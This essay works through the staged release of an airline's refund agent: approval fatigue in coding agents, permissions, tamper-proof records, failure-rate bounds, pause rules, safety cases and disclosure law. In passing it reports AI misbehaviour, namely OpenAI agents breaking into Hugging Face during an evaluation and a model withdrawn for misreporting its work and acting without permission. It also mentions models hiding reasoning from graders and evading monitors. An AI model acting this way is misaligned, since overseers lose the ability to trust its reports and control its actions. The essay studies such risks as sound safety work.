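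The paper also uses product descriptions and earlier research to classify benefits and risks, but does not measure how large they are. Mitchell and colleagues concede that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful and, if the agent is accurate, more efficient. They mention the hope that very capable systems could help with climate change and hunger, but say that even these systems should remain under some human control.

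Coding agents provide the strongest practical reply. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a change that Anthropic made for most subscribers in August 2026. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, now reviews each of the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Business customers who adopted this mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and the agent can work for hours without waiting for anyone. If people barely look at what they approve, making them approve every step gives up this extra work for little added safety.

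The 25% comes from the company that sells the product. The customers chose to adopt the new mode, so they may already have differed from the others, and a pull request can be useless. Still, the reply is a good argument against making people approve every action. How strongly it counts against Mitchell and colleagues depends on what they mean by full autonomy. In their table of levels, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code. Elsewhere they limit the term to agents that do so "beyond predefined constraints", and a classifier that can block commands is such a constraint. The airline's agent has a fixed set of tools and can't write code, so it isn't fully autonomous by either definition, even if it works unattended.

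### How carefully people approve

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) and let 116 through. The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue.

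Refund clerks may do better than this, because they know the policy and a wrong refund is probably easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code. The airline can find out by adding known mistakes to the queue and using software to block payment on any that a clerk approves. It also needs the clerks' catch rate to calculate how high the agent's failure rate could be, since they may miss some failures. If clerks find no failures in 300 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.3% if they catch 30 of 40 planted mistakes, and 7.4% if they catch only 13.6% of them.

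How carefully people review also seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, and infers that they read plans but approve individual requests without reading them. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they preferred a different approach. Even so, the airline would do well to show a clerk the whole case on one screen, with the booking record, the rule and the amount, instead of asking for approval at every tool call.

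Users can supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when necessary, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each action to monitoring. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical details or corrections.

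A programmer can interrupt a coding agent because it works for minutes at a time. An airline's agent can issue a refund in a second, so a clerk can step in only if the airline delays the payment after the agent's decision.

### Permissions, delays and records

An agent can misuse only the access it has. The airline could have the customer pick a booking on a screen, then give the agent access to that booking alone until the conversation ends. This would have prevented the agent from cancelling the Chicago ticket instead of the Denver one. However, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the agent can't help a family with three bookings, someone at the airline will probably suggest giving it access to everything rather than configuring that case.

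Mistakes also do less harm if staff can undo them. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. An airline's agent probably takes irreversible actions more often. If the airline holds each refund for a day, staff can stop a wrong one, and the customer waits only slightly longer.

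For every case, the airline should record the versions of the model and the policy, each tool call and its result, what the agent told the customer, and who approved the refund. It should also record how long the clerk took to approve it, because a series of two-second approvals is a sign that nobody is reading the cases. The agent must not be able to change these records.

Commercial agents vary widely in how well customers can monitor and stop them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues studied 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 10 provide detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning. Another 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Four can run by themselves with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them. The airline should ask for a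 switch that stops refunds alone, so that a payment problem doesn't also stop the agent from answering questions about departures.

### A staged release

Suppose clerks have handled 300 refund requests with the agent's proposals in front of them and found no failures. By the $3/n$ rule, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In the next stage, the agent handles 1,000 further cases alone, but only refunds of fees up to \$50, such as a charge for a bag that the airline lost. At the 1% limit, the expected loss is

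$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$50 = \$500$$

The airline will probably lose less, because the true failure rate is probably below the limit. But \$500 is an average, and even at exactly 1% there is about a 5% chance of more than 15 failures, which could cost over \$750. If every refund were wrong, the airline would lose \$50,000. Failures may not be independent, since one successful trick can produce a hundred of them, so a large loss is more likely than the arithmetic suggests.

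The \$50 cap must also limit what customers can lose. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, she loses at most \$50 and can still ask a clerk. A wrongly cancelled ticket could cost her much more, so at this stage the agent is not allowed to cancel anything.

The same calculation can be turned around to find out how much the airline can let the agent pay. If it accepts an expected loss of $B$ over $N$ cases and has $n$ clean cases so far, the cap on each refund is

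$$L = \frac{B\,n}{3N}$$

With $B = \$500$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the cap is $n/6$ dollars, which is \$50 after 300 clean cases and about \$167 after 1,000. To let the agent refund \$420 tickets at the same expected loss, the airline needs 2,520 clean cases.

A clean record supports letting an agent act alone only if the cases in it resemble those to come. Correctly refunding 2,520 bag fees shows little about how an agent will handle cancellations, which depend on four conditions and sometimes on a doctor's letter. While the agent handles bag fees on its own, the airline should therefore have it propose decisions on cancellations, leave the final decision to a clerk, and count those cases separately. The airline should also keep a separate count for disrupted days. Until the agent has worked through several of them with a clerk approving each decision, its clean record is a reason to let it act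 alone only on quiet days.

### When to widen, pause or withdraw

The airline should write its rules for these decisions before the release, while nobody has a failure to explain away. It might require 1,000 cases without a failure before widening the agent's powers. The airline would have to check all 1,000, because no clerk now sees them beforehand. If staff check a random 100 and find no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. For simple fees, a program can do most of the checking by comparing each refund with the booking record.

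A few early failures can justify a pause. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, it would have only about a 2% chance of failing four or more times in its first 100 cases, so four failures suggest that the rate is higher. A single serious failure, such as a payment to a stranger, is enough.

OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for its own training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff should pause an activity when an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, the staff on call saw an alert and let the evaluation run. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. For an airline with a similar overhead,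 monitoring would add two cents to a ten-cent conversation.

A slow response can be far more expensive than a fast one. In the 2026 Medicare case in Australia, access in June was discovered only in August, and the government was notified in September. Suppose the airline's agent handles 100 fee refunds a day, and a trick that spreads online makes 20 of them wrong. At \$50 each, the airline loses \$1,000 if it notices after a day and \$60,000 if it takes two months, even though the cap on each refund is the same. The one-day hold helps only if somebody notices the trick within the day.

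Withdrawal makes sense when a fault returns after a repair, when nobody can find its cause or contain it, or when supervision costs more than having clerks do the work. A developer can also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults would be serious in a staged release, because a supervisor couldn't rely on the agent's account of its work, and any approval step that the model had to start could fail.

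### What an update does to the evidence

Littlewood's cautious rule would discard all the clean cases after an update, but the airline can keep part of its evidence if it gives the new version old requests on a copy of the database and compares the decisions. The new version can fail only on requests where the old one would have failed or where the two differ. If $d$ is the share of requests on which they differ,

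$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

Suppose the old version handled 3,000 cases without a failure, so its failure rate was below about 0.1%. If the new version makes the same decision on 300 randomly chosen requests, $d$ is below about 1%, and the new version's failure rate is below about 1.1%. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.) This would put the agent roughly back at the \$50 stage. If the new version makes the same decision on 3,000 requests, the limit on its failure rate falls to about 0.2%.

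The comparison saves a lot of work because a program can do it, and people need to read only the cases in which the versions differ. But the new version may make the same refund and describe it wrongly to the customer, so someone has to check the messages as well. The comparison also misses uses that the update has made possible, because old requests don't include them. A new model doesn't change the refund tool, the one-day hold or the clerks' skill at spotting mistakes, so all the evidence about those still applies.

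### A safety case for the airline's agent

A safety case is meant to show a manager or regulator how the airline's test results, limits, records and rules for pausing together justify releasing the agent. The UK AI Safety Institute defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, and Anthropic has adopted this definition. Safety-critical industries already use such documents, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why an advanced system is safe enough to develop or release.

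A safety case has three parts. The claim is what its writers want to establish, the evidence is the facts they have, and the argument explains why the facts support the claim. "The agent is safe" is too vague to check. The airline could instead claim that if the current version of the agent refunds fees of up to \$50 on days when the airline has cancelled fewer than 5% of its flights, the expected loss over the next 1,000 cases will be no more than \$500. Four smaller claims support this one.

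| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case costs more than \$50 | All payments go through a tool that rejects larger totals | The tool's code, and failed attempts to exceed the limit | A customer may split one request into several cases |
| The agent failed in no more than 1% of cases like those the clerks saw | A higher rate would probably have produced a failure in 300 cases | The clerks' decisions, and how many planted mistakes they caught | The clerks may have missed failures |
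| **Weakest link:** the next 1,000 cases will resemble those 300 | The fees, policy and customers are the same | The mix of requests in both periods | A trick may spread, or customers may start asking for something new |
| Staff can stop the agent before losses grow | Payments wait a day, and staff check the records daily | Drills in which someone plants a fault and times the response | A new kind of failure may raise no alarm |

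Writing the claims down exposes problems that might be missed in the test results alone. If the clerks caught only three out of four planted mistakes, the limit on the failure rate is 1.3%, and the claim should be \$667, not \$500. The airline can then check more cases or accept the larger figure.

The third claim is the weakest because it depends on next month's customers, whom the airline can't observe before release, whereas it can attack the refund tool and measure the clerks' attention in advance. If a trick raised the failure rate to 5%, the expected loss would be \$2,500 unless staff paused the agent in time. The fourth claim therefore has to make up for the third claim's weakness, and the airline would probably get more from spending money on drills than on another hundred simulated conversations.

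For more powerful systems, Anthropic thinks a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, though it thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Such a limit is much harder to support than the airline's, because the \$500 figure rests on trials in which a failure does little harm, and nobody can run 300 trials in which a failure would be a catastrophe.

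### OpenAI's proposal for training

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, before the agents had any customers, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. It doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

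The documents would cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, how they contain it, and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to keep records of agents' activity that no one can alter, and to track whether models recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI also wants developers to stop automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers.

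卜's article for Chinese readers, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review training runs. After the training team writes its case, someone outside the team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

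The people who write safety cases usually want the project to go ahead, and the dissent addresses this weakness. An airline could do the same by asking an experienced fraud investigator to spend a day looking for flaws in the table above. The veto is harder to assess, because everyone who would hold it works for the company whose training run they could stop.

The blogger thezvi welcomes the proposal but would also give the board and technical staff vetoes. He would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, much as the airline can learn from refunds that its tool rejects. He also worries about listing risks one by one, and doubts that even a full list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

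OpenAI has since extended the idea beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it isn't yet sure how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. An airline's release stages follow the same logic.

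Later that month, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, and argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals. The argument seems sound, but it is also a reason to doubt that any company will follow such rules for long if its rivals do not.

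### What outsiders can check

An airline that buys an agent has to rely largely on what its supplier discloses. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents, including sandboxing, safety evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. That made 240 entries, and they found no information for 135 of them. Business platforms, the kind an airline would be likely to buy, had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries empty compared with 44% for chat agents.

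Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The count is only two in one of the paper's case studies.) A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute, because it doesn't describe the tools, permissions and instructions that turn the model into an agent. According to the AI Agent Index website, 25 of the 30 disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no public information on testing by outsiders.

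An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public about a developer's testing, though the developer may have done some. They invited the companies to correct the entries, and four gave substantive comments. The index describes agents as of 31 December 2025 and leaves out those made for a single field, so it wouldn't include an airline's own agent.

Responsibility for an airline's agent is hard to assign because several companies build it. One company trains the model, another builds the platform, and the airline writes the policy and connects the database. Each can test its own part and assume that somebody else has tested the whole. Only the airline sees the finished agent, so it will have to run that test itself.

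Independent experts can check more if a developer gives them inside access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Depending on the assessment, assessors may see unfinished models, source code and training data. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge.

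Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Thezvi considers the assessors credible but points out that they don't have the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

### Legal duties and the costs of disclosure

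The law requires some disclosure, mostly from the companies that train the largest models. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They don't have to get an independent audit, but they must disclose how far they use outside evaluators. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Among other things, developers must give technical information to companies that build products on their models, which could help an airline's supplier. Developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they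 comply.

The airline could not learn from either set of rules whether its agent handles refunds correctly. A wrong refund is far from a critical safety incident under the California law, and a document about a model's catastrophic risks is unlikely to mention insurance clauses. The EU's Act has a simpler rule for companies that deal with the public: people should know when they are talking to an AI system unless it is obvious. On the Act's original timetable, this rule applied from August 2026. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

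Disclosure also has risks. If the airline announces that the agent pays refunds of up to \$50 without a clerk, some people will make false claims for just under that amount. A full list of the failures found in testing would show people how to commit fraud until someone fixed them. Similarly, publishing the details of a developer's monitors could help people evade them, and publishing code or training data could reveal trade secrets to competitors. The California law lets developers remove such material from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

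Most of the information a customer or regulator needs would be of little use to a thief. The airline can publish how many cases it checked, how many failures it found, when the agent's version last changed, and how to reach a clerk. It can show the thresholds and unrepaired faults to an auditor who is bound to keep them confidential. When it buys an agent, it can require the same disclosures in the contract, including test results for the exact version it will use and notice before that version changes.
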